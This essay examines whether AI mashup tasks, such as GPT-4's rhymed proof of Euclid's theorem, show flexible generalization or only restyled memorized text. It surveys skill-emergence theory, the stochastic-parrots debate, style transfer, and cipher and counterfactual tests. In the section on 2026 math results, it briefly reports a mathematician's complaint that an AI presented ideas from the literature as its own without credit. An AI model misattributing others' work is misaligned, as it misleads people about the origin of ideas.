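# What cross-domain mashup tasks reveal about generalization versus style transfer

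## What a cross-domain mashup task is

A cross-domain mashup task asks a language model for one piece of work that must satisfy the standards of two or more distant domains. A well-known example is a mathematical proof in rhyming verse, which must be correct as mathematics and also work as a poem. Researchers have used such requests as a quick test of whether a model can combine things it learned separately, but they disagree about whether passing shows that.

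The rhyming proof became famous through GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Researchers at Microsoft, a close partner of OpenAI, had begun experimenting with an early version the year before. One of their first requests was a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, "with every line that rhymes". The educator Punya Mishra reproduces the prompt and the sixteen-line answer in *An Euclidean coincidence*.

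The poem uses Euclid's argument. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Suppose there were only finitely many primes. Multiplying them all together and adding one gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of them. But every whole number above 1 has at least one prime divisor, so there must be another prime, which contradicts the supposition. GPT-4's poem follows these steps in order over eight couplets, with the multiplication and addition in a single couplet: "Multiply them all together, / And add one, just to be clever."

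Sébastien Bubeck, the mathematician who led the Microsoft team, described his reaction to the poem at an MIT seminar that March: "At that point, I was like: What is going on?" Cade Metz reported the remark in the New York Times in May 2023 (the article also ran in the Khaleej Times as *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*). By then the team had published a 155-page paper, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which credited GPT-4 with a "deep and flexible understanding" of human concepts and skills. Several of the team's other tests were also mashups. The team asked for the same proof as a dialogue in the style of a Shakespeare play, and GPT-4 wrote short rhyming lines with plenty of "thou" and "dost" that are not much like Shakespeare's. They also asked for a letter to Mahatma Gandhi's wife, in Gandhi's voice, backing an electron for US president.

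Other researchers were less impressed. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told the Times that the paper was closer to a PR pitch, and that its introduction conceded that the approach was subjective and informal. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, thought GPT-4 was powerful but saw no clear sign that its text came from human-like reasoning.

The coincidence in the title of Mishra's post is that Mishra had given ChatGPT the same task a few months earlier. In *ChatGPT3 writes a Mathematical Proof (in verse)* (Mishra, 2023), the first attempt rhymed but was wrong. It claimed that squaring a prime and adding one must give another prime, which is false for 5, since 26 is 2 times 13. The second attempt praised the theorem without proving it. The third had roughly the right argument but rhymed "proof" with "proof". Mishra had also written a verse proof of the theorem in 2010, which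 Mishra thought was better than ChatGPT's, so the idea of putting Euclid's proof into rhyme predates the Microsoft team's work with GPT-4.

### Lem's electronic bard

This kind of test appeared in fiction before the technology existed. In Stanisław Lem's *The Cyberiad*, a book of comic science fiction published in English in 1974, the inventor Trurl builds a machine that writes poetry. His rival Klapaucius demands a love poem "expressed in the language of pure mathematics", mainly tensor algebra. Klapaucius wants the machine to fail, as the University of Maryland's *I was reading in the hammock…* points out, so the request is a test within the story too. Trurl protests that love and tensor algebra do not go together, but the machine has already begun to recite. De Smedt's *Modeling Creativity* (2013), a doctoral thesis on creative computer programs, uses the exchange as its epigraph.

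The poem, which Buhler (2002) gives in full in *Poetry from Lem's Cyberiad*, is very funny and relies on double meanings. Vectors dream of matrices, lips converge, and the lover sees "the eigenvalue in thine eye". It contains no mathematics that could be wrong, because Klapaucius asked only for the language of mathematics, and a large stock of technical words with romantic second meanings is enough for that. A rhyming proof has to use mathematical reasoning as well. The two requests sound alike but test different things, which is a good reason to sort mashups into types before arguing about them.

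### Three kinds of mashup

The rhyming proof puts known content (what is said) into a known form (how it must be said). The content here is Euclid's argument, and the form is couplets. Both existed long before the prompt, so the model has to supply only a way to express the argument in couplets.

Other mashups set several requirements for a short text and leave the model to work out what to say. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, asked GPT-4 for three sentences about dueling that show a self-serving bias, a metaphor, a statistical syllogism (an inference from what most members of a group are like to what one member is like) and a piece of everyday physics. GPT-4 wrote as a boastful duelist who calls the duel a "dance with steel", is as sure of winning as of gravity, claims to be nimble like most duelists of such renown, and would blame any defeat on uneven ground. The answer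 shows all four but is one sentence too long. It has no standard source text, whereas the poem has Euclid's proof.

A mashup can also merge two concepts into a new one, as "cyborg" merges organism and machine. Cognitive scientists call the result a blend, a new concept that takes structure from two inputs through an abstraction that fits both. Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, asked models to blend pairs of unrelated things and give the abstraction. From the economist Adam Smith and bacteria, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 made a "market colony", with the abstraction "autonomous agents whose local signals generate collective order without central control". The colony specializes by division of labor, which comes from Smith, and "evolves its exchange protocols", which is true of neither Smith nor bacteria.

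The kinds of mashup task differ in how a judge can check them. A judge can check the rhyming proof by reading once for the logic and once for the rhymes, and the second reading requires no knowledge of mathematics. For the dueling text, the judge can use a checklist. A market colony can't be split into separate checks like these, because the judge has to decide whether the abstraction holds for both inputs and whether the new concept uses it.

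### What a language model learns

A model's abilities on these tasks come largely from its training data. Developers train a neural network to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, throughout a huge body of text, without writing in the rules of verse or proof. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) lists encyclopedias, academic articles, books, websites and computer code as sources of this text. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) compares the prediction task to reaching the bottom of a page in mid-sentence and guessing how the next page begins. If a Harry Potter novel breaks off just before saying what Harry does not know how to do to the Horcruxes, the cursed objects he is hunting, then "destroy" and "find" are likely continuations and "sandwich" is not. The network outputs a probability for every possible next token, and training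 adjusts the network so that these probabilities fit the text better. To write, the program picks a token using the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

Learning to predict text can teach a network a great deal. A network that has learned how proofs go will predict the next line of a proof better, and one that has learned rhyme will do better at the ends of couplets. But storing passages also improves prediction. Millière and Buckner note that deep networks can memorize the answers to millions of randomly labeled examples, where there is no rule to learn. Training rewards both general patterns and stored passages, and does not record which of them a given answer drew on. Developers cannot simply inspect the finished network to find out, because the strategies that models learn "arrive inscrutable to us", in the words of Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*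 (2025).

### Four terms, and one poem

Generalization is success on cases that differ from those in the training data, so a test cannot establish it without knowledge of what the training data contained. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) points out that the training data of large models is often not public, which makes it hard to say whether the striking examples that accompany a model's release reflect successful generalization.

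Compositional generalization is success on new combinations of parts that were each learned separately. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning by Analogy*, offer an everyday case: someone who has never seen a peacock eat rice can picture it, having seen a chicken do so. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) has a stricter one, in which a model learns to turn commands into actions:

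| Stage | Command | Correct output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | jump twice after run | RUN JUMP JUMP |
| Training | run and turn left | RUN LTURN |
| Test | jump twice and turn left | JUMP JUMP LTURN |

The training data includes jumping twice, turning left and the word "and", but never this combination of them. The test works because the experimenters control the training data and keep the test combinations out of it, which nobody did for the rhyming proof.

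Style transfer means changing the manner of a text while keeping what it says, as when a program turns "Shut up! the video is starting!" into a polite request for quiet. *Mind the Style Gap* (2025) evaluates how well the content survives and how strongly the new style comes through. In *Text Style Transfer*, Mukherjee and Dušek (2024) reserve the term for rewriting an existing text and treat writing a new text in a given style as a related task. By this definition, GPT-4's poem is not quite style transfer, since the prompt supplied no proof to rewrite. However, GPT-4 may have restyled a proof it had memorized.

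Surface recombination means joining learned phrases, templates and styles without using their meaning. ChatGPT's first attempt for Mishra looks like an example, because it uses the connecting words of a proof by contradiction ("suppose", "now, consider", "therefore") but makes a false claim in the middle.

GPT-4's successful poem fits the last three descriptions. If it is compositional generalization, the model has learned Euclid's argument well enough to express it in any suitable words, has separately learned to rhyme, and at each step finds words that both make the argument and rhyme. The line in which the finite list "needs eviction" seems to fit this account, because "eviction" rhymes with "contradiction" and also states the conclusion.

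Now suppose the model did style transfer. It would start from the textbook proof, more or less word for word, and convert it step by step. The poem should then keep the textbook order, with rhymes added, and it does. Many of the rhymes fall on padding that a reader could delete without harming the argument, such as "just to be clever", "oh wonder" and "it's just a matter of time".

Surface recombination would leave much the same evidence. "Assume we have a finite list" is a stock phrase of this proof, and the phrases of a much-copied proof tend to appear in the right order whether or not the program uses their meaning. The padding is also made up of stock phrases.

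Even a close reading of the sixteen lines cannot show which of the three accounts is right, because the accounts differ about what was in the training data and what happened inside the model. They also overlap. If the training data contained no rhymed version of Euclid, even a mechanical restyling would count as success on a new combination, and the question would then be how much that kind of combination matters.

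Philosophers knew before there were chatbots that two speakers could produce the same sentences from different knowledge. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) discusses a miniature language of a hundred sentences. One speaker might know the parts of the sentences and a rule for combining them, while another might have memorized each sentence separately. Their sentences alone wouldn't show which speaker was which, but with a language model, researchers can sometimes get further evidence by examining its internal workings. A model that names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas may have stored that answer or may be combining two facts. Anthropic's researchers found an intermediate step for Texas inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and replaced it with California. The answer changed to Sacramento, which is strong evidence that the model was combining two facts.

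### Two readings of a success

On one reading, a good mashup shows that the model can flexibly combine what it has learned, because it has the argument and the verse form as separate abilities and can bring them together on request. On the other reading, a good mashup is familiar content in a familiar style, and it surprises readers because they find the combination hard and assume it must be hard for the model too. The second reading does not require pure memorization. Millière and Buckner recall the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, now known as Blockhead, which holds a human-like conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic store. They suggest treating "it is only a Blockhead" as the hypothesis to refute, and think that the evidence on language models does refute it. Someone could agree with them and still think the rhyming proof is weak evidence of flexible combination.

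That is because whether language models generalize is a separate question from whether a mashup is good evidence that they do. Some evidence on the first question doesn't involve verse. Physics World reported that in 2026 an OpenAI model used ideas from algebraic number theory to pass a limit that the mathematician Paul Erdős had expected to hold in a plane geometry problem. Such results don't settle the second question, and Bubeck's later practice suggests a reason for doubt. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes Bubeck's August 2025 test of GPT-5, which used a theorem from a paper too recent to be in the training data, a safeguard that the 2022 poem lacked.

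The two readings disagree on five questions. The first is whether the combination was new to the model or someone like Mishra had already published it online. The second is whether the content is right, since a reader who enjoys the rhymes may not check the proof. The third is whether form is a separate layer inside the model that it can apply to any content, or whether the words of the verse and the steps of the argument depend on each other from the start. The fourth is whether the two ideas are merged, as in a successful blend, or only placed side by side. The fifth is whether one success implies others, so that a model that can rhyme Euclid's theorem can also rhyme a less famous one, or the same one with a condition changed. Philosophers call a general version of this last property systematicity, and they were debating whether neural networks have it decades before GPT-4 wrote its poem.

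## The case that mashups show flexible combination

People who take a good mashup as evidence of flexible combination are usually relying on an argument like this:

1. The training data did not contain the combination.
2. Producing it requires both abilities at once.
3. The output succeeds on both counts.
4. Therefore the model can freely combine abilities that it learned separately.

Sergey Levine, who works on robots at the company Physical Intelligence, gave an example in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. A language model can write a recipe in the International Phonetic Alphabet, the symbols that dictionaries use to show pronunciation. Levine called this compositional generalization. He was sure that no model had seen such a recipe before, because he thought people only use the alphabet for single words. But he conceded that there is arguably "nothing profoundly new here", since the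 model has seen plenty of words spelled that way and only has to string them together as it would in English. His claim about the training data is also too strong, because phoneticians transcribe whole passages, such as Aesop's fable of the North Wind and the Sun. A model has therefore probably seen running text in the alphabet, if not a recipe.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, prefers an example about ideas. On Sana's podcast *Rethinking AI's power and limits*, Hinton described how GPT-4 explains why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. It replies that the energies and timescales are very different, but that a hotter heap generates heat faster, and a bomb with more neutrons produces neutrons faster. Both are chain reactions. Hinton thinks GPT-4 can do this because training forces a network to squeeze a huge amount of text into a limited number of connections, and storing the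 shared structure of two things once takes less room than storing each separately. On this account, the model has found links between distant subjects before anyone asks for them, which is why Hinton calls the idea that models only paste together old text "completely wrong". In a StarTalk interview that The Singju Post transcribed, however, Hinton left open whether a program without anything like human mortality could write as Shakespeare did.

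A few examples can't justify the word "freely" in the conclusion, because a model that manages one recipe and one analogy might fail at most others. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), Sanjeev Arora of Princeton and Anirudh Goyal of Google DeepMind tried to fill this gap with a mathematical argument that a large enough model must be able to handle most combinations of its skills, including ones it never saw. Their opponents hold that language models are "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper co-authored by the linguist Emily Bender. It means a program that combines text it has seen "without any reference to meaning" (quoted in Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text*, 2024).

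### From prediction errors to skills

Arora and Goyal do not analyze how training works. They start from the scaling laws, formulas that researchers fitted to many training runs and that predict how a model's error on new text falls as the model and its training data grow. The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. For each word in a text, take the probability that the model gave to that word before seeing it, divide 1 by it, and take the logarithm. The loss is the average of these numbers. One well-known version of the law is

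loss = 1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of tokens in the training data.

The 1.61 is the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove because a writer could nearly always have continued in more than one way. The other two terms are the excess entropy, the part of the loss that comes from the model's own limitations. For a model with 70 billion parameters (N) and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text (D), the formula gives a loss of 1.86, of which 0.25 is excess. If N and D are both ten times larger, the loss is 1.73, of which 0.12 is excess. The total falls by only 7%, but the excess halves. So a small drop in loss can accompany a big change in what a model can do, provided that the model's misunderstandings show up in the excess.

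Arora and Goyal illustrate this with a classic test sentence: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers know that "they" are the councilmen. If the model is split evenly between the councilmen and the demonstrators, its loss on the question of who feared violence is log 2, all of it excess because a human reader has no doubt. Arora and Goyal assume more generally that one could add multiple-choice comprehension questions to unseen texts so that the model's loss on the questions closely tracks its excess entropy.

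Next, they picture texts and skills as two rows of points. A text is anything from a paragraph to a few pages. A skill is any ability that a reader needs to understand it, such as following the word "because", dividing two numbers or noticing irony. A line joins each text to every skill it requires. The lines are random, as if each text were written by picking a few skills at random and composing something that needs them all. A model's competence on a skill is the share of texts joined to that skill whose questions the model answers correctly. Competence on a pair of skills is the same share among texts joined to both. This setup doesn't require a list of the skills or an explanation of what happens inside the network when it combines them.

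The scaling laws describe a model's errors on new text. If texts mix skills at random and there are very many skills, most new texts contain combinations that were not in the training data, so a model that rarely makes errors on new text must be handling new combinations.

### An example with a hundred skills

Suppose there are 100 skills and a million unseen texts, each needing eight skills drawn at random. Each skill is then needed in about 80,000 texts. Suppose also that the model fails on 10% of the texts. Arora and Goyal count each failure against all eight of the text's skills, even though the model may have failed because of only one of them. That makes 800,000 counted failures, or 8,000 per skill on average, so average competence is 90%.

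The average could hide trouble, though. Nobody knows where a trained model's errors lie, so the theory has to allow for any pattern. If all the black marks landed on 20 unlucky skills, the model would fail on half of the texts that need each of those skills. Random mixing prevents this, because a text that needs one of the 20 usually needs five or six of the other 80 as well, and those take their share of the marks. The central theorem puts a limit on the piling up. Errors cannot reach β times the average on a fraction α of the skills if

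m × θ × [αβ log β + (1 − αβ) log((1 − αβ) / (1 − α))] > H(θ)

Here m is the number of skills per text (8), θ is the fraction of failed texts (0.1), and H(θ) is −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ), about 0.47 with logarithms to base 2. H(θ) reflects how many ways there are to choose the failed texts. The left side reflects how unlikely it is that a random graph would link any given choice of failed texts to the unlucky skills so often. With α at 0.2, the inequality holds once β reaches about 3.07. So for at least 80 of the 100 skills, the model fails on no more than 31% of the texts that use the skill.

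Now make the model and its training data ten times larger. The excess halves, and the model fails on 5% of texts. Join the texts end to end in random pairs. Each of the 500,000 double texts needs 16 skills, which one can also regard as eight random pairs of skills. A double text fails if either half fails, so at most 10% of them do. The figures are the same as before, eight random items per text and 10% failures, so the theorem gives the same guarantee, this time for pairs of skills. Each further tenfold increase doubles the size of the group:

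| Scale | Single texts failed | Texts joined together | Joined texts failed, at most | Guarantee covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1× | 10% | 1 | 10% | single skills |
| 10× | 5% | 2 | 10% | pairs |
| 100× | 2.5% | 4 | 10% | groups of four |
| 1,000× | 1.25% | 8 | 10% | groups of eight |

(The theorem needs far more texts than groups, so the lower rows require a much bigger supply of texts than a million.)

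When two texts are joined into a double text, the two skills in a pair can come from different halves. This is an odd sort of combination, since no question concerns both halves. But the joining mostly makes the result neater, and averaging within single texts gives a similar one. If texts mix skills at random and the model fails on 5% of them, then, averaged over all pairs of skills, it also fails on 5% of the texts that need a given pair.

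In a December 2023 talk, *Emergence of Complex Skills in LLMs*, Arora said that a tenfold increase in scale doubles k, the number of skills a model can combine in one task. With 10,000 skills there are about 10^32 ways to draw eight, and a training set of 10 trillion tokens can contain only a tiny fraction of them, so most combinations would be new to the model. The Skill-Mix tests grew out of this theory, and larger models did combine more skills. Hinton told Quanta Magazine that this work was the most rigorous case yet against the view that GPT-4 merely parrots its training data.

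### Does real text mix skills at random?

Yu and colleagues, including Arora, describe random mixing as the theory's key assumption. Arora called the framework "plausible" in the abstract of a 2024 conference talk, *Emergence of unexpected complex skills in LLMs*, and Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the assumptions "are not crazy by any means". The random mixing assumption has some merit. To understand the sentence about the councilmen, a reader must resolve the pronoun, grasp causes, and know something about permits and demonstrations. Across many texts with ambiguous pronouns, the other skills needed will vary widely.

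Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* that complex combinations of skills follow a long-tailed distribution, in which a few are common and most are very rare. They also grouped skills by how often instructions call for them together, then used the groups to write training examples. A small model trained on those examples scored 36.3 on a test of complex instructions, compared with 30.8 for the same model trained on random pairings, some of which made little sense as instructions.

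This matters a lot for the rhyming proof. If one text in a thousand needed rhyme, one in a thousand needed proof by contradiction, and texts mixed skills at random, then about one in a million would need both. A corpus of a billion texts would contain around a thousand rhymed proofs by contradiction, so the combination would not be new. If real corpora contain far fewer, as seems likely, a model could fail on every one of them with almost no effect on its average loss, so a low loss would not guarantee that it can write rhymed proofs. So either the model had plenty of examples or the theorem doesn't apply. A defender can answer that a rhymed proof needs many more than two skills, so the full set would be new even under random mixing. That is fair, but the argument then rests on the finer skills and no longer on the distance between poetry and mathematics, which is what first impressed people.

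Arora and Goyal answer parts of this. Their theorem lets the errors fall anywhere, so it doesn't depend on a model erring evenly. A more general version allows some skills to be much more frequent than others. They also let the corpus consist of separate clusters, such as newspapers, science and coding. But within each cluster the skills of a text are still independent draws, and they say the theory guarantees competence only on texts from the same distribution as the training data. A rhyming proof appeals to people because it looks like it comes from outside that distribution.

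### Does a lower loss mean more skill?

The other big assumption is that prediction error measures competence. Arora and Goyal support this with a small theorem. Wherever a model's excess entropy is ε, there is a two-choice question about the next word that the model gets wrong with probability at most √(2ε), so if the excess is 0.02, the error is at most 20%. They admit that these questions are fairly artificial, and the theorem doesn't show that ordinary comprehension questions behave the same way.

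The experimental evidence is mixed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) cites earlier work in which models with equal loss performed differently after further training on particular tasks. But *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites newer evidence that models with equal loss and the same training data have equal capabilities, even if their sizes and designs differ. This supports Arora and Goyal's argument. The same paper also cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale, so a lower loss may bring more ability overall without improving a particular task. That finding is compatible with Arora and Goyal's argument, since they claimed competence only on most skills and most groups, and only up to some error rate.

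A theory of this kind can also predict uneven progress. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) starts from a similar picture of texts and skills and derives both the emergence of complex skills and plateaus, where a larger model does no better.

The larger problem for mashups is that the theory is about reading. It defines competence as answering questions about a text somebody else wrote, and Arora and Goyal leave writing and conversation to later work. Plenty of people can follow a rhymed proof but could not write one. Arora also told Quanta Magazine that the work is an argument for originality and has no bearing on accuracy: "It has to hallucinate." Invention is fine in a duelist's boasts, but accuracy is half of what the task asks for in a proof, so a judge has to check each half separately every time.

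I think the theory does make it more believable that large models can handle unfamiliar combinations of skills that often occur near each other.

 It gives much less help with combinations from opposite ends of the library.

### New mathematics in 2026

Mathematics now provides much stronger evidence that models can go beyond familiar material. When a model solves a problem that experts have failed to solve for decades, the solution was almost certainly not in its training data.

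On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a singularity in finite time. A singularity is a point where the calculated speed becomes infinite, which is impossible in nature. Whether this can happen was one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort had begun a week earlier. Scientific American reported that OpenAI certified the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The same month, Quanta Magazine reported that a language model had found a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, a way of describing the sphere consistently with complex numbers. Mathematicians had been trying since 1947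 to find one or prove that none exists.

The result most like a mashup came in May, when a model proved a new theorem by joining two distant fields, plane geometry and algebraic number theory. As OpenAI (2026) recounts, Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart, and he conjectured in effect that regular grids are nearly the best arrangement. The model disproved this with number systems from algebraic number theory, whose symmetries translate into unusually dense patterns of points. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, the improvement is about 1% more pairs each time the number of points doubles, where Erdős expected virtually none. The tools had been standard for decades, but the mathematicians involved had considered it far-fetched to apply them to this problem.

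The model's own contribution to each result is less clear. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up Navier–Stokes after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related problem. OpenAI denies this. A mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* warned that AI tends to present every idea as its own, and reported recognizing "very similar ideas in the literature that weren't credited". Neither complaint makes the finished proofs less new, and combining known ideas to solve an open problem is what compositional generalization would look like at its best.

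The strongest models of 2026 do seem able to combine what they have learned in new ways, as the argument concludes, but the rhyming proof is weak evidence for this. Evidence favors one account over another only if it is more likely on the first than on the second. Suppose someone starts with even odds between a model that combines flexibly and one that can only restyle what it has memorized, and thinks the first would produce a good rhymed version of Euclid's proof 90% of the time and the second 80%. Seeing the poem should raise their confidence in flexible combination from 50% to 53%. Now suppose the flexible model has a 10% chance of solving a famous open problem and the restyling model has a 0.1% chance. Seeing a correct solution should raise their confidence from 50% to 99%. The numbers are invented, but the difference between the two cases doesn't depend on their exact values. It arises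 because a model could have memorized Euclid's proof from countless textbooks, while the Navier–Stokes proof was in none.

The 2026 results also can't show what GPT-4 was doing in 2022, because training has changed. *Parrots No More* (Balsinde, 2025) summarizes a May 2025 talk in which Arora described one of the changes. Developers now let a model attempt large numbers of problems whose answers a program can grade, then train it further on its own correct attempts, and it gets better even at topics it did not practice. Arora thinks this would make no sense if models were parrots. A recent model may therefore have abilities that GPT-4 lacked when it wrote its couplets. Even a model that can invent a proof may simply restyle an old one when asked for one of Euclid's proofs in rhyme, since the request requires nothing more.

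## The case that mashups show only surface recombination

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) was mainly about the costs of ever larger language models. Bender, Gebru and colleagues urged developers to weigh the environmental and financial costs first, and to document their training data instead of "ingesting everything on the web". The phrase "stochastic parrots" became far better known than these recommendations because people wanted to know whether a program that writes fluently understands what it writes.

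Bender's answer goes back to a thought experiment she devised with the linguist Alexander Koller in 2020. Two people on separate islands talk by telegraph over an undersea cable, and a clever octopus taps it. The octopus has access only to the signals, yet it gets so good at predicting replies that it can cut the line and impersonate one of the islanders. Then the other islander sends plans for a catapult and asks for advice on building it. The octopus has never seen a rope or a coconut, so it can only send back the sort of thing islanders usually say about each other's plans. Bender and Katz (2026) still use the octopus in their slides to argue that a learner with access only to words learns only patterns in the words.

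The argument is that a model writing a rhyming proof about primes has learned which words tend to follow which in proofs and in couplets, and produces text that fits both patterns. On this view, the mathematics comes from the reader, who knows what a prime is. In *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, Bender describes language models as systems that "closely model which bits of words tend to co-occur" and calls them synthetic text extruding machines. Bender also rejects the slogan "AI is a stochastic parrot", partly because the original paper was about the models of 2020, two years before ChatGPT.

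The claim that language models recombine text without understanding it is hard to test, since a program could in principle write flawless proofs without understanding any of them. Bender and Koller did make one testable prediction, that no model trained purely on text could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a critic's post on the forum LessWrong, quotes this and remarks that the "goalposts have since shifted slightly". Another critic, segyges, complains in *Polly Wants a Better Argument* that people use the argument against all language models, including those whose training connects words to something outside text. I think this complaint is fair. Recent models also train on automatically graded problems, so they get feedback on whether their answers are correct, which the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment never got.

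A narrower claim can be tested without deciding whether the model understands the material. Surface recombination depends on phrases and patterns that are plentiful in the training data, so it should succeed when the content and the form are both common, and get worse as either becomes rare. It should also tend to produce the familiar answer when a familiar task is slightly changed. For example, Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes also works if one multiplies the listed primes together and subtracts one instead of adding one, as long as the list includes 2 and 3. A model that is reciting would probably still write "add one", even if the prompt asked for a rhymed proof that subtracts.

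### Restyling without understanding

Engineers built style transfer programs, for example to turn casual English into formal English, well before chatbots. Researchers rarely had many pairs of sentences with the same meaning in two styles, so they often worked from two unmatched sets of text, such as positive and negative restaurant reviews.

Juncen Li, Robin Jia and colleagues published a simple method called *Delete, Retrieve, Generate* in 2018. The program counts which phrases are much more common in text of one style than in text of the other. It deletes those phrases from the input, finds a similar sentence in the other style, and fills the gap with phrases from that sentence, using a neural network to smooth the result. A program of this kind can turn "the soup was cold and tasteless" into "the soup was hot and delicious" by replacing "cold and tasteless" with a phrase from a happy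 review of some other soup. This requires only word counts and a bit of grammar. The program would struggle with "I should have eaten the menu", where no single phrase expresses the complaint. The soup example also shows how loosely the field used the word "content", because the new sentence says the opposite of the old one.

Researchers scored these systems on style strength, content preservation and fluency. They measured style strength by training a separate classifier to recognize the target style and counting how many outputs it accepted. They measured content preservation by how many words the output shared with the input or with a person's rewrite, and fluency by how predictable the output was to a language model. Each score is easy to game on its own. A program that copies its input gets full marks for content, and one that always prints "The food was delicious!" gets full marks for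 style. Some researchers therefore multiplied the scores. If a copying program gets 0 for style and 1 for the other two, its average is 0.67 but its product is 0.

Scores for style, fluency and word overlap don't measure whether the output is true. Suppose a program turns "there is no largest prime" into "there is, forsooth, a largest prime". The style is archaic, the sentence is fluent, and four of the five original words remain. A system could do well on all three scores and still invalidate every proof it rewrote. GPT-4 does not work by deleting and retrieving phrases, so we cannot infer from the earlier systems how it wrote its poem. But their history does mean that a convincing change of style is poor evidence of understanding.

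### GPT's house style

Writing the famous proof in rhyme was also easier than it looks. *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (Walsh, Preus and Gronski, 2024) compared about 5,700 poems by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in 24 forms and styles and on some 40 subjects, with about 3,700 poems from two American poetry websites. Apart from a few outliers, every GPT-4 sonnet had exactly 14 lines, and the typical villanelle and sestina had the correct 19 and 39. The human poets followed the forms less strictly. For example, Bino A. Realuyo's sonnet "Euler's Equation" has 15 lines, and he calls the last one "a rebellion, the fifteenth line of a sonnet".

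Within the forms, though, the models' poems were much alike. In GPT-4's poems, 60% of stanzas had four lines, compared with 17% in the human poems. About 90% of GPT-4's poems had at least one end rhyme, compared with 65% of the human ones. Three quarters of GPT-4's poems contained "echo" or "whisper". Asked for a limerick about social commentary, GPT-4 wrote five four-line stanzas in rhyming couplets. Walsh and colleagues call this a default mode that sometimes appears even when the prompt specifies something else.

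The couplets that GPT-4 wrote for the Microsoft team are very close to this default, and the proof they contain has been copied many times. The surface recombination view predicts success on such a task, so the poem is a very weak test of that view.

However, a model that writes in a narrow style by default may still be able to write in others. Walsh and colleagues deliberately kept their prompts plain, and they report that in related experiments the poems seemed to become more complex when the prompts named particular authors. The study also compares two models with poets from hundreds of years. A single poet who wrote 2,880 poems to order would probably repeat favorite words too.

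### Probable and improbable answers

Poems are hard to mark, so the better evidence comes from tasks with one correct answer. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a program trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is likely text, even if likelihood has nothing to do with the task. They tested this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The decoding procedure is the same whether the hidden sentence is likely or unlikely, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the sentence was likely and 13% when it was unlikely.

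The size of the shift mattered too. A shift of 13 is over a hundred times more common on the internet than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. When the shift was 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." This answer has the right number of words, and the first four are the right length. Surface recombination would look much like this from outside, since the model found a fluent sentence that fits the general shape of the message.

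Their multiplication test is closer to a mashup, because it puts the same content in different forms. GPT-4 multiplied pairs of three-digit numbers correctly 46% of the time when they were written in digits, but only 17% of the time when they were written in words with alternating capitals, like "tWo HuNdReD". If the model could do the arithmetic equally well in any format, its accuracy should have dropped much less. Some of the drop may come from difficulty reading the numbers, though, since odd capitals break words into unfamiliar tokens.

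OpenAI's o1, previewed in 2024 and trained to work through a problem in steps before answering, depended much less on the familiar than GPT-4 did. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1 almost closed the gap between common and rare versions of several tasks. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 92% for the most likely sentences to 47% for the least likely. The gap between common and rare tasks also returned when the researchers made them harder, for example by asking o1 to sort words that all began with "i". The remaining dependence on the familiar showed up mostly on difficult tasks.

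McCoy and colleagues suspected that people would show weaker versions of these effects. Readers often take "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter got the candle, because the literal meaning is so unlikely. McCoy and colleagues did not test people on the ciphers.

### Changing the rules

The third prediction was that a model will give the familiar answer to an altered question. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 tasks that language models did well and changed a basic assumption in each. The models had to add in base nine, where there is no digit 9 and 27 + 62 makes 100, use a version of the programming language Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. The researchers also asked much easier questions, such as which number comes next in base nine, to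 check that a model had understood the new rule.

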